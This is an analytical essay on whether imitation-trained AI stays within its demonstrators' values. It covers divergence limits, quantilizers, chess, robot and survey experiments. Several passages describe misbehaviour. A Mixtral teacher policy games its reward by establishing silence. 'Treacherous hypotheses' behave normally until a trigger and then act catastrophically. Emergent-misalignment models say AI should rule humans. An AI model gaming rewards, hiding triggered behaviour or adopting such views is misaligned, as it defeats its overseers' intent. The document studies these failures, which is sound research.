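Theorem 5 concerns events that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. Suppose an event would have had probability $p$ over $t$ steps. If the true hypothesis stays among those kept, and if the world responds to an act in the same way whoever chose it, the event's probability under the imitator is at most roughly

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\big(\ln(1/p)\big)^3}$$

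when $p$ is extremely small. The guarantee is "polylogarithmic" because it improves only with a power of the logarithm of $1/p$.

Even in a very favourable case, with two possible acts, a prior weight of one half on the truth, an $\alpha$ of 0.005 and a life of 100 steps, Theorem 5 guarantees that the imitator causes an event less than 1% of the time only if the demonstrator's probability of causing it is below about $10^{-42{,}800}$. A cruder argument requires only a probability below about $10^{-32}$. Since $\theta$ is at most 1, no act becomes more than twice as likely at any step, so the event becomes at most $2^{100}$ times as likely over the whole life. Theorem 5 gives a tighter bound than the crude argument only for lives of hundreds of billions of steps, because its bound grows with $t^2$ while the crude one doubles with every step.

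The guarantee is much stronger for acts the demonstrator would never do. If the true hypothesis gives an act zero probability, the minimum is also zero, and querying the demonstrator won't produce the act either. So when the top of the choice range is zero, the imitator's probability is zero too, except for the $\alpha/w$ chance that the true hypothesis is left out of the minimum.

All this again requires realizability. The list of hypotheses can be very broad, and could include every program that runs in time proportional to the length of its input. Even so, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that a computational model of a real demonstrator will never match the demonstrator exactly. They think an imitator would plausibly remain safe if the closest hypothesis were safe, but they don't prove it.

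Other researchers questioned the result in the comments on the forum post where Cohen presented it, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worried about treacherous hypotheses, which predict the demonstrator perfectly until some chosen moment and then predict a catastrophic act. If many of these begin with more weight than the true hypothesis and each picks a different moment, the program has to query the demonstrator once for each. Christiano thought the true hypothesis might easily take 100 more bits to write down than a treacherous one. There could then be about $2^{100}$ treacherous hypotheses, and no one could answer that many queries.

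Cohen replied that a treacherous program must contain a way to predict what the demonstrator would do, plus instructions for when to act differently, so it should be longer than the honest program. Christiano answered that part of a program can be more complex than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. They disagreed about which programs are short, and neither had a proof.

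Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, instead thought most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian reasoning. Gradient descent, which developers use to train networks, adjusts one network step by step and doesn't keep a weighted list of hypotheses.

### What changes when the demonstrator is a pool

The theorems allow a demonstrator whose behaviour varies at random, so a pool can replace the doctor if some hypothesis describes the whole mixture. Suppose half the doctors in a pool always tell the truth and half always stay vague. At first the program has too little evidence to estimate the proportions, so it makes many queries. With more evidence, every hypothesis it keeps predicts something close to a 50–50 split. The minimums then add up to nearly 100%, the queries almost stop, and the program reproduces the split.

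The queries therefore reflect uncertainty about the pool, not disagreement within it. A developer who wanted the program to ask for help with contested questions could take the minimum over the individual doctors instead. The program would then act alone only to the extent that all the doctors would act the same way. Truth-telling and vagueness would both get zero probability, because at least one doctor never tells the truth and at least one is never vague, so the program would hand back every prognosis forever.

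To reproduce the mixture, each query also has to go to a member of the pool chosen at random by weight. That may be feasible for a hospital with forty doctors, but the people who wrote web text aren't available to answer questions. If a developer's staff answered for them, the staff's values would decide the cases where the program couldn't work out what the pool would do.

A pool also probably has a smaller prior weight $w$ than one person, because describing a thousand people's habits takes more bits than describing one person's. With a prior that favours short programs, each extra bit of description halves $w$. If the developer halves $\alpha$ to match, the limit on queries becomes about 16 times higher.

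### Choosing among an imitator's outputs

Developers rarely stop at imitation. The simplest way to get more from an imitator is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a program draws $n$ outputs, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring. Consider a harmful act that the imitator produces once in a million outputs, and suppose the scoring rule mistakenly ranks it above everything else. The program returns the act whenever it appears at least once among the $n$ outputs, which has probability

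$$1 - (1-p)^n \le np.$$

Best-of-$n$ therefore raises the act's probability at most $n$-fold. With 1,000 samples, the limit is one in 1,000.

This limit applies to each selection, and the increases from repeated selections can multiply. Suppose the harm requires ten acts in a row, each with a probability of about 25%, so that the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million. If the program draws four candidates at every step and keeps the best, the probability of each harmful act can rise to about 69%, and the probability of the whole sequence to 2.3%. If the program instead drew four complete sequences and kept the best, the probability of the harmful sequence would be at most four in a million.

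A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), selects slightly differently. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her paper, gives the example of a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the imitator's possible acts by score, keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction $q$ of the imitator's probability, and samples from those in their original proportions. An act that had probability $p$ now has at most $p/q$, so its probability rises by a factor of at most $1/q$. If $q$ is 0.1%, a one-in-a-million act again has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of being chosen.

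*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely to be safe even if nobody inspects the apples. If the imitator's acts cause an expected harm of $c$, the quantilizer's cause at most $c/q$, so a developer who will accept an expected harm of $r$ needs a $q$ of at least $c/r$. Choosing $q$ is difficult because the developer has to estimate $c$, which depends mostly on rare acts that the developer may never have seen.

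Both methods can take a model outside the choice range. If every demonstrator lies 10% of the time and the score favours lies, a quantilizer that keeps the top-scoring 10% of the imitator's acts always lies. Neither method can produce an act that the imitator gives zero probability.

### A limit on divergence

The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning with a restriction on how far the new behaviour $\pi$ may move from the imitator $\beta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance as

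$$D(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the developer allows at most $k$ nats, and training raises the harmful act's probability from $p$ to $x$. Looking only at whether the act occurs can't increase the divergence, so

$$k \;\ge\; x\ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p} \;\ge\; x\ln\frac{1}{p} - \ln 2.$$

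The last step drops a small positive term and uses the fact that $x\ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x)$ is never below $-\ln 2$. Rearranging gives

$$x \le \frac{k + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

For $p$ equal to one in a million and $k = 5$, the limit is $5.69/13.82$, or about 0.41. The worst permitted behaviour almost exactly reaches this limit, so the weakness isn't an artefact of the proof.

| Method | Limit on the act's probability | If the imitator's probability is one in a million |
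|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 samples | $np$ | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, top 0.1% | $p/q$ | 0.1% |
| At most 5 nats of divergence | $(k+\ln 2)/\ln(1/p)$ | 41% |

If the imitator were a million times less likely to perform the act, the last figure would only halve, to about 21%. The divergence depends on the logarithm of each increase, so making an act a million times as likely adds only twice as much divergence as making it a thousand times as likely.

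The best-of-$n$ method limits the harmful act more tightly than its divergence from the imitator alone would guarantee. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. A cap of 5.9 nats on its own would permit the harmful act up to 48% of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 keeps it below 0.1%. To guarantee the same limit by capping divergence alone, a developer would have to set the cap at about 0.006 nats.

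Many developers subtract a penalty from the score instead of setting a strict limit. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the divergence, the best possible behaviour multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ and rescales. When no two outputs' scores differ by more than $5\lambda$, an act becomes at most $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely. That is a much better guarantee than 41%, but it no longer holds when rewards over a long conversation add up to a total that is large compared with $\lambda$.

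### Staying close to a learned model

All of these limits depend on the probabilities the imitator assigns, which may be wrong. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that penalizing a system for acting differently from a learned model of people can fail even when penalizing it for acting differently from the people themselves would have worked.

Part of the problem is that imitation training penalizes a model heavily for giving low probability to something people do, but only lightly for giving some probability to something they never do. Giving 1% probability to an act that no demonstrator would take raises the model's average penalty by only 0.01 nats. A later stage of training can then make the act common with a moderate divergence from the imitation-trained model. The divergence from the demonstrators, however, is infinite, because they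 give the act zero probability.

The paper's main theorem shows that more data doesn't necessarily solve this. The theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts the demonstrators well, there is another that behaves identically until some event first happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. If the event is easy to describe, the second program is only slightly longer. If it is 20 bits longer, the altered programs have about a millionth of the total weight, and no amount of data from before the event can reduce that share, because both kinds of program make the same predictions until then.

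Reinforcement learning can exploit this. After the event, switching to the reward-maximizing behaviour requires at most about 14 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, however long the behaviour continues. A larger training set leaves fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the simplest remaining one becomes more complex extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

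They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by a copy of Mixtral. After each of the student's replies, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive an automatic classifier rated the reply. Mixtral's base model also served as the imitator, and the teacher's divergence from it was limited to either 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

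The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence let many replies fit into one conversation. The teacher used most of its allowance in the first few turns to establish a pattern of mutual silence, which the base model then assigned a high probability of continuing. With 20 nats, it could also switch from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it chose the untrained base model's teaching over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

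If real teachers behaved this way in more than one conversation in 22,000 (about $e^{10}$), a 10-nat limit would let a policy always behave this way, even if the limit were measured from the teachers instead of the model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues think it implausible that teachers are silent so often, and conclude that the policy stayed close to the model while moving far from the people. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured how often the people who wrote Mixtral's training text wrote such scenes. The experiment also doesn't test the whole theory, because silence was simple for reasons other than maximizing reward, and the theorem's ideal imitator is very different from a trained network. The results come from three runs at each limit, excluding a fourth 10-nat run that the researchers discarded because it earned too little reward.

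Other measures of distance aren't necessarily safer. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A limit of 0.1 would let a policy take an act 10% of the time even if a perfect imitator would never take it.

The proposed alternative measures divergence from a cautious imitator, which gives each act the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns. In the doctor example, the ordinary Bayesian average lies 1.9% of the time, so an allowance of 4 nats lets a model lie every time. The cautious imitator gives lying zero probability, so no finite allowance permits it. If the leading hypotheses include the true one, the cautious imitator never gives an act a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy within $k$ nats of the imitator is then also within $k$ nats of the demonstrator.

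The drawback is that the optimized model must sometimes stop and ask for help. Also, nobody yet knows how to build the cautious imitator at the scale of a language model. An obvious substitute is to train several networks and take the minimum of their probabilities, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might not cover all the relevant hypotheses. Hubinger had raised a related point in the earlier discussion, that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. If they all make the same mistake, taking the minimum won't remove it.

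Even a perfect version of the divergence limit would keep the model close only to the pool as a whole. If a demonstrator supplies a fixed share $w_i$ of the conversations, the probability of any conversation under the mixture is at least $w_i$ times its probability under that demonstrator. A model that behaves exactly like that person therefore diverges from the mixture by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$ nats, however long the conversation lasts. An allowance of 5 nats is enough to copy anyone who supplies at least 0.7% of the pool, and 14 nats is enough for any one of a million equal contributors. The optimized model might then hold a real person's complete set of views, well inside the profile range, but which person it copied would depend on the scoring rule.

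## Experiments in which the demonstrators are known

To compare a real model with its demonstrators, researchers need to know how each demonstrator behaves. They know this for chess players, who have ratings, and for simulated experts, whose beliefs the researchers choose. They also know it for robot operators, because anyone can check whether the robot finished the task. Nobody has a comparable record of people's honesty, so most of the direct evidence concerns skill.

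### Chess players

Zhang and colleagues trained several networks, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. One was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. Each game was a string of characters recording the moves and the result. The models received no ratings, rules or board positions, so they had to infer the position from the moves. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

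Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. The researchers had rated those levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having them play several hundred games on Lichess.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, though another passage of the paper gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 scores about 93% of the points against a player rated 1000, so the model capped at 1000 was much better than its best demonstrator. The gain appeared only at low temperatures, as the theory of majority voting predicts. The model capped at 1500 didn't beat its cap at any temperature.

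To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers examined 100 games that the model capped at 1000 played against the weakest Stockfish level. For each position, they compared the move the model played with 100 moves sampled from the same model at temperature 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Stockfish's best move | One of Stockfish's five best moves |
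|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The gain averages only about two percentage points per move but exceeds five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low temperature helps a lot in a few positions and little elsewhere, presumably because it stops the model from blundering. Even near temperature 0, the model found the best move less than a third of the time. It beat all its demonstrators by avoiding bad moves and rarely needed to find excellent ones.

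Their explanation for the third model's failure is that stronger players are less diverse. They measured diversity by the normalised entropy of the moves people made in a position. With $m$ legal moves, it is

$$-\frac{1}{\log_2 m}\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \bar\pi(a \mid s),$$

which is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all the legal moves are equally common. If there are 20 legal moves and players divide equally between two of them, it is about 0.23. The researchers sampled a million games from each training set and averaged this number over roughly 3,000 positions in which they had more than 100 recorded moves. The average fell as the cap rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 in the same way.

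This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the measure covers mainly openings and endings. It also gives the same number to a position where players divide between two good moves as to one where they divide between a good move and a blunder, though a vote is useful only in the second case. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size cannot play above about 1500 without seeing the board, since two models with different caps ended up at about the same rating. Training the same network on games by much stronger players would help distinguish the two explanations.

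Zhang and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which the conditions for a useful vote held by design. Each of five simulated experts sorted points into ten categories using the correct rule with its own random distortions. A model trained on 10,000 of their answers beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. In another test, several language models answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately at lower temperatures. But nobody knows how well the people who wrote those models' training text would have done on the questions, so this doesn't show that the models beat their demonstrators.

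The Maia chess models were built to predict the moves of players at a particular level. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained a separate network for each of nine rating bands between 1100 and 1900. Each network predicted moves best for players near its own band, and the best predictions were right about half the time. According to the notes published with the software, the models play better than the players they learned from, because each makes the typical move for its band. A Maia model can therefore be the best available imitation of players rated 1100 and still beat most of them. This doesn't require stronger players in the pool, since players of the same strength make different mistakes.

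These results support the claim that a vote can remove lapses, since a player who leaves her queen undefended still wanted to win. But a chess rating doesn't measure what a vote does to differences of taste. Suppose 55% of players open with the king's pawn and 45% with the queen's pawn, and both openings are sound. Near temperature 0, the model always opens with the king's pawn, which doesn't lower its rating. If the two groups disagreed about euthanasia instead, the loss of the smaller group's view might be the most important thing about the model.

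### Simulated experts

In a simulation, researchers can decide exactly what every demonstrator believes. Abreu and colleagues took the structure of a real database of facts and replaced the names with invented ones, so that no language model could have learned the answers beforehand. They gave each simulated expert its own version of the database. In one experiment, each fact in an expert's version had a 20% chance of being correct. Otherwise, the program replaced the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as a different country. The researchers generated 10 million short paragraphs stating the experts' beliefs and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on them.

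With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, the same as each expert's. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

The number of experts matters as much as their accuracy. If five experts are each right 20% of the time and no two make the same mistake, at least two give the right answer on only 26% of the facts. On another 41%, exactly one is right and the five answers tie. A vote that breaks ties at random would be right about a third of the time.

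The number of possible answers also matters. On a yes-or-no question, all 80 mistaken experts would give the same wrong answer, so the vote would almost never be right, as with juries whose members are usually wrong. Many moral questions, such as whether a certain lie is acceptable, are yes-or-no questions.

#### Specialists

Abreu and colleagues next gave the experts different specialities. They divided the facts into 5,000 topics and let each expert know either 1% or 10% of the whole. If $s$ is an expert's accuracy on a topic, the expert wrote down a fact on that topic with probability

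$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha).$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how closely experts keep to what they know. At 0 they write about every topic equally, and at 1 they never write about a topic they know nothing about. The experiments used values from 0.8 to 1. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it was more accurate when $\alpha$ was higher.

Even the lowest value tested, $\alpha = 0.8$, assumes that experts hold back a good deal on topics they don't know. At that value, someone who knows a topic perfectly is five times as likely to write down a fact about it as someone who knows nothing. If one expert in ten knows the topic and the rest know nothing, that tenth supplies 36% of the statements about it. That is enough to outvote scattered mistakes, but not a misconception that all the others share. Outvoting a shared misconception would take more than half the statements,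 which requires an $\alpha$ above about 0.89.

The main difficulty in applying the result to values is that people don't avoid a subject just because they behave badly in it. The experiment didn't include a demonstrator like someone who sells a fake cure and constantly writes about it.

#### Facts that no expert knew

In a harder test, each question required combining two facts, and no expert knew both. An expert on films might know who directed a certain film, and an expert on geography might know where that director was born. The model had to give the director's birthplace. The experts in this test never made mistakes, and the researchers used a larger model with a billion parameters. They trained it on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 examples, each combining facts from within one expert's speciality.

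| Method | Correct answers on combinations no expert knew |
|---|---|
| Guessing from which answers commonly go with the second relation | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Training with more varied phrasing | 37% |
| Letting the model write out the intermediate step | over 60% |

The model could state nearly all the individual facts, so its failures came from not combining them. Writing out the intermediate step helped because it split one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could answer.

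A model that can combine facts can also combine facts with principles, so its choices depend on whose principles it uses. Suppose Gita knows that a charity's money ends up with an armed group, but doesn't mind. Hal thinks nobody should fund armed groups, but believes this charity is harmless. Both donate. A model that took the fact from Gita and the principle from Hal would refuse to donate, which is outside their choice range because neither of them ever refuses.

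Hal would probably agree with the model once he learned the fact, but Gita wouldn't. In the experiment, both halves of an answer came from one accurate database, so a correct combination was always an improvement. With values, a combination can be logical and still depend on a premise that half the demonstrators reject.

### Robot operators

Robot experiments use real people, and their results are less encouraging. The most useful dataset for this purpose comes from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), a study of several learning methods on eight robot tasks. In one task, a robot arm must pick up a square nut and fit it onto a peg. Six operators of different skill each supplied 50 demonstrations. The dataset's labels divide these equally into good, okay and bad.

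Kuhar and colleagues used these recordings to test their filter, which learns from a graded sample to recognise good demonstrations. They compared it with choosing demonstrations at random and with choosing only those labelled good. Half of every training set was the best graded demonstrations when the operators were familiar, but the whole set came from ungraded recordings when they were new.

| Operators | How the researchers chose | Good demonstrations | Robot's success rate |
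|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | at random | 68 of 100 | 44% |
| Familiar | with the filter | 93 of 100 | 66% |
| Familiar | good ones only | 100 of 100 | 66% |
| New | at random | 18 of 50 | 20% |
| New | with the filter | 39 of 50 | 44% |
| New | good ones only | 50 of 50 | 46% |

With familiar operators, replacing about a quarter of the training set raised the success rate by half without adding any data. The filter also raised a real robot's success at stacking cubes from 50% to 80%, though that figure comes from only ten attempts.

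More surprisingly, the trained robot did far worse than every one of its demonstrators. According to Kuhar and colleagues, every complete demonstration of this task ends with the nut in place, so even the "bad" operators succeeded in the recordings, and an exact imitator would succeed every time. The robot failed at least a third of the time with the best data and four times out of five with the worst. Since none of the demonstrations showed the robot how to fail, the clumsier ones lowered its success rate by making the task harder to learn.

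Experiments with simulated bodies gave a similar result. *Imitating the Imperfect* created six demonstrators by mixing the movements of a well-trained program with those of a poorly trained one. In one test, the share of good movements ranged from 10% to 90% across the demonstrators and averaged 50%. In the other, it averaged 10%.

| Simulated body | Average score, half the movements good | Average score, a tenth good | Ordinary imitation of the half-good pool |
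|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,016 | 1,816 | 1,342 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,989 | 5,222 | 2,318 |
| Swimmer | 191 | 71 | 21 |
| Walker | 3,097 | 1,063 | 308 |

On all four bodies, a model that imitated the half-good pool scored lower than the average of a pool in which nine movements in ten were bad. It was therefore probably worse than its weakest demonstrator. The likely cause is that errors built up over a sequence of movements.

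The same paper's method of sorting good movements from bad did much better, scoring 6,085 on the ant with the half-good pool. But the model also practised, with the sorting as a reward, so the score doesn't show what imitation alone achieves.

#### Whether variety helps

More data doesn't always make up for inconsistent demonstrations. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which introduces a large collection of first-person video, reviews earlier evidence. In the 2021 robot study, training on 300 demonstrations from the six operators led to less success than training on 200 from one experienced operator. In another project, pooling data from several robots and operators made any single task harder to learn, but pooling across many tasks overcame the problem.

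*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that differences between demonstrators can interfere with a model's learning even when all of them are experts, and identifies differences in speed as a major cause. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization*, describe how this happens. When an operator pauses, the camera records the same scene several times, and the action recorded with it is sometimes "stay" and sometimes "move". Yang and colleagues re-spaced the points in each recording so that each step between points covered a similar amount of movement and change of speed. This improved success rates by about 25% on three real tasks, and it worked with data from different operators.

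Variety also helps when it comes from showing a model several ways to do the same task. *DiscoDemo* (2026) used a program to generate such demonstrations for four tasks, and kept only successful attempts that passed a safety filter. Models trained on them succeeded 62% of the time in simulation, compared with 40% for the best alternative. On a real robot, the rates were 78% and 39%. The demonstrations came from a program, so pooling people's demonstrations may not have the same effect. But the results suggest that a model can benefit from several good methods, because together they prepare it for a wider range of situations.

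Removing differences in pace could be a mistake when the behaviour expresses a value. Yang and colleagues had to design their method to delete idle pauses but keep the deliberate slowing before a delicate movement. A doctor's pause before she gives bad news could be a habit of speech, or she could be deciding how much to say. Someone who cleans up her demonstrations has to decide which it is, without a success rate to check the decision against.

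#### Unequal shares

Parekh and colleagues tested their prediction that a network learns rare behaviours badly. They trained a simulated arm to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced training set had 21 demonstrations for each position. In the unbalanced sets, one position had 9 and the others had 27 each, so the total was still 63. In another task, the arm had to open a drawer when a light was on and move a slider when it was off, with 15 demonstrations of each or 10 of one and 20 of the other. They trained the arm ten times on each set. It was significantly worse at each of the five behaviours when that behaviour was the rare one.

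A trained program supplied these demonstrations, so the shares are of behaviours rather than people. The behaviours didn't conflict, since the block's position or the light always showed which one was right. Similarly, if few people write about how to comfort a grieving child, a model may do it badly even though no majority disagreed with them.

Repeating the rare demonstrations until the shares were equal mostly fixed the problem, except for the block on the right, where a switch often got in the arm's way. That behaviour needed more varied examples, which repeating the same few didn't provide.

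Automatic balancing can give poor demonstrations more weight, a failure that matters more for values. Parekh and colleagues tested an existing method, Re-Mix, which gives more weight to whatever a model has so far learned badly. With 60 good demonstrations of the picking task and 30 poor ones, Re-Mix raised the poor ones' weight from 33% to 53%, apparently because they were harder to imitate. The researchers' own method cut it to 6%. Neither method had information on which demonstrations were good, only on how well a model could learn to predict them. Applied to moral conduct, such methods could amplify an unpopular view or almost erase it, depending on how predictable the people who held it were.

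### Honest and harmful text

A few experiments on language models are more closely related to values, because the researchers controlled which kinds of text the models were trained on. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) asked how a model trained on both true and false statements could come to favour the true ones. They hypothesised that truthful authors share features, so a model can learn to recognise a truthful kind of author, or "persona".

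The researchers tested this with simulated authors who each understood some arithmetic symbols correctly and others wrongly. In one version, authors who were right about one symbol tended to be right about the others, and a model trained on their text could answer truthfully even in cases where it hadn't seen truthful authors give the answer. In the other version, being right about one symbol didn't make an author more likely to be right about the others, and the model did much worse in such cases. What the model learned therefore depended on how the true statements were distributed among authors as well as on how many there were. The researchers also found that training a language model to answer one set of questions truthfully made it more truthful on unrelated topics.

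This matters for values because people's good qualities may or may not occur together. If authors who are honest about money are usually honest about health, examples of honest accounting could make a model more honest about medicine. If the two are unrelated, as they were for the accountant and the doctor, the model has no general "honest author" to learn.

#### Emergent misalignment

The same process can work in the other direction. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an already post-trained OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding examples. In each, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples discussed morals or politics.

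The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects. On eight questions they had selected, about a fifth of its answers were seriously harmful or hostile. Some recommended dangerous acts, and others said that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The second comparison is more informative about what the model had learned, because the assistant's code was equally insecure whether or not the user had asked for it. But the code implied different things about the assistant, since someone who secretly gives a trusting user unsafe code is probably malicious or careless.

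An exact imitator would behave similarly, because seeing such code would lead it to give more weight to malicious writers, just as seeing a telltale abbreviation led it to give more weight to nurses. This is only an analogy, because training changes the network itself rather than just adding text to a conversation. But it fits the finding that the harm depended on the apparent motive.

Whether the model left its demonstrators' range depends on which demonstrators we count. Another language model, Claude, wrote the 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it doesn't normally call for AI to rule over humans, so the trained model had acquired attitudes that Claude didn't have. But those attitudes were probably within the range of everyone whose writing went into GPT-4o's original training, since web text includes the words of many villains. The narrow examples seem to have moved the model towards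 one end of that already very wide range.

The effect is weaker when the model is trained on fewer distinct bad examples or when they are mixed with good ones. Betley and colleagues found less misalignment when they used only 500 of the examples, even if the model went through them more times. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, mixed correct and deliberately incorrect answers in different proportions. A small share of incorrect answers produced little or no measurable misalignment, and the share needed for a clear effect varied by subject. They also found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

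A model that reproduced a fixed mixture of its demonstrators would have no such threshold, because it would be malicious as often as its examples were. The dilution results suggest that a trained model sometimes treats a small number of bad examples as exceptions, and a large number as evidence about what kind of assistant it should be. This is reassuring for a developer with a few bad examples in a large, careful training set. But a gradual change in the data could also produce a sudden change in conduct, so tests of a model trained on one dataset may not predict how a model trained on a slightly different one will behave.

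In these experiments, the researchers could easily agree that the extreme answers were bad. The same mechanism could spread values on which people reasonably disagree. For example, a developer might train an assistant on thousands of examples in which it declines to help with small tax dodges. The model might learn to respect tax law, or it might become more deferential to governments in general. The demonstrators may agree about the taxes but disagree about governments, and the examples don't show whose view of governments the model should follow.

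## Language models compared with human populations

Researchers know how thousands of people answer surveys, judge moral dilemmas and divide money in economic games. They can ask a language model the same questions and compare its answers with people's.

Some studies compare averages, such as the sum a player typically gives away. This tests the score range, which is usually so wide with thousands of players that almost any model falls inside it. Comparing single answers tests the choice range, and almost no model can fail this test. A respondent usually answers each question once, so in the data her probability is 1 for the answer she gave and 0 for the others. In a large survey, nearly every option is chosen by someone, so its choice range runs from 0 to 1. Few studies compare combinations of answers, which would test the profile range.

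Comparing the spread of answers is more informative, because it tests whether the model reproduces the mixture. If 31% of people call an act wrong, an exact imitator at temperature 1 calls it wrong in 31% of fresh conversations. A model that calls it wrong 1% of the time is inside the choice range but doesn't reproduce the mixture. This test requires a good estimate of what people think. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), for example, describes a comparison in which models play only about 100 respondents per question, but the human figures come from the complete surveys.

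Most published comparisons involve assistants such as ChatGPT, which are not trained purely by imitation. Their results show the combined effect of pooling and everything the developer did afterwards. A direct test of whether pooling keeps a model's values among those of its demonstrators requires a base model or a model whose later training was also imitation.

### The first opinion surveys

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine language models. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option and compared it with the share of people who had chosen that option. Their measure of similarity is

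$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of options. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the answer scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

The table compares two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the post-trained text-davinci-003.

| Respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
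| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The base model was closest to poorer and moderate respondents, while the post-trained model was closest to richer and liberal ones. Those richer and liberal respondents resemble the contractors who trained InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had degrees, although Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI hasn't published who trained its commercial models. The groups that every model represented badly included people over 65, and almost none of the InstructGPT contractors were that old.

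But the change in the model's relative similarity to different groups was small compared with the overall drop in similarity. After post-training, the model was less like every group in the table, including those it had moved towards relative to other groups. All 60 demographic groups in the study were also closer to the general public than any of the nine models was.

Part of the drop comes from the model's answers becoming less varied. On most questions text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, and it gave more than 99% to approving of Joe Biden. When the researchers sharpened each group's answers towards its most common view, the model matched the sharpened views of liberals and moderates well, so its answers were close to the majority view within those groups.

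The measure heavily penalises a model for always giving the majority answer. If people divide 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 0.6, while one that answers yes or no with equal probability scores 0.9. A base model could score well by giving every answer equal probability on every question. The results give some reason to worry about this, since ada, a smaller and less capable base model than davinci, scored higher than davinci for every group in the table.

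Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took the same approach across countries. They gave an Anthropic assistant 2,556 questions from international surveys. Its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers most like those of speakers of those languages.

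One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The assistant gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. If we treat each country's average as one demonstrator, the assistant is far outside the range of these three. It is still within the range of individuals, since many people in each country chose democracy.

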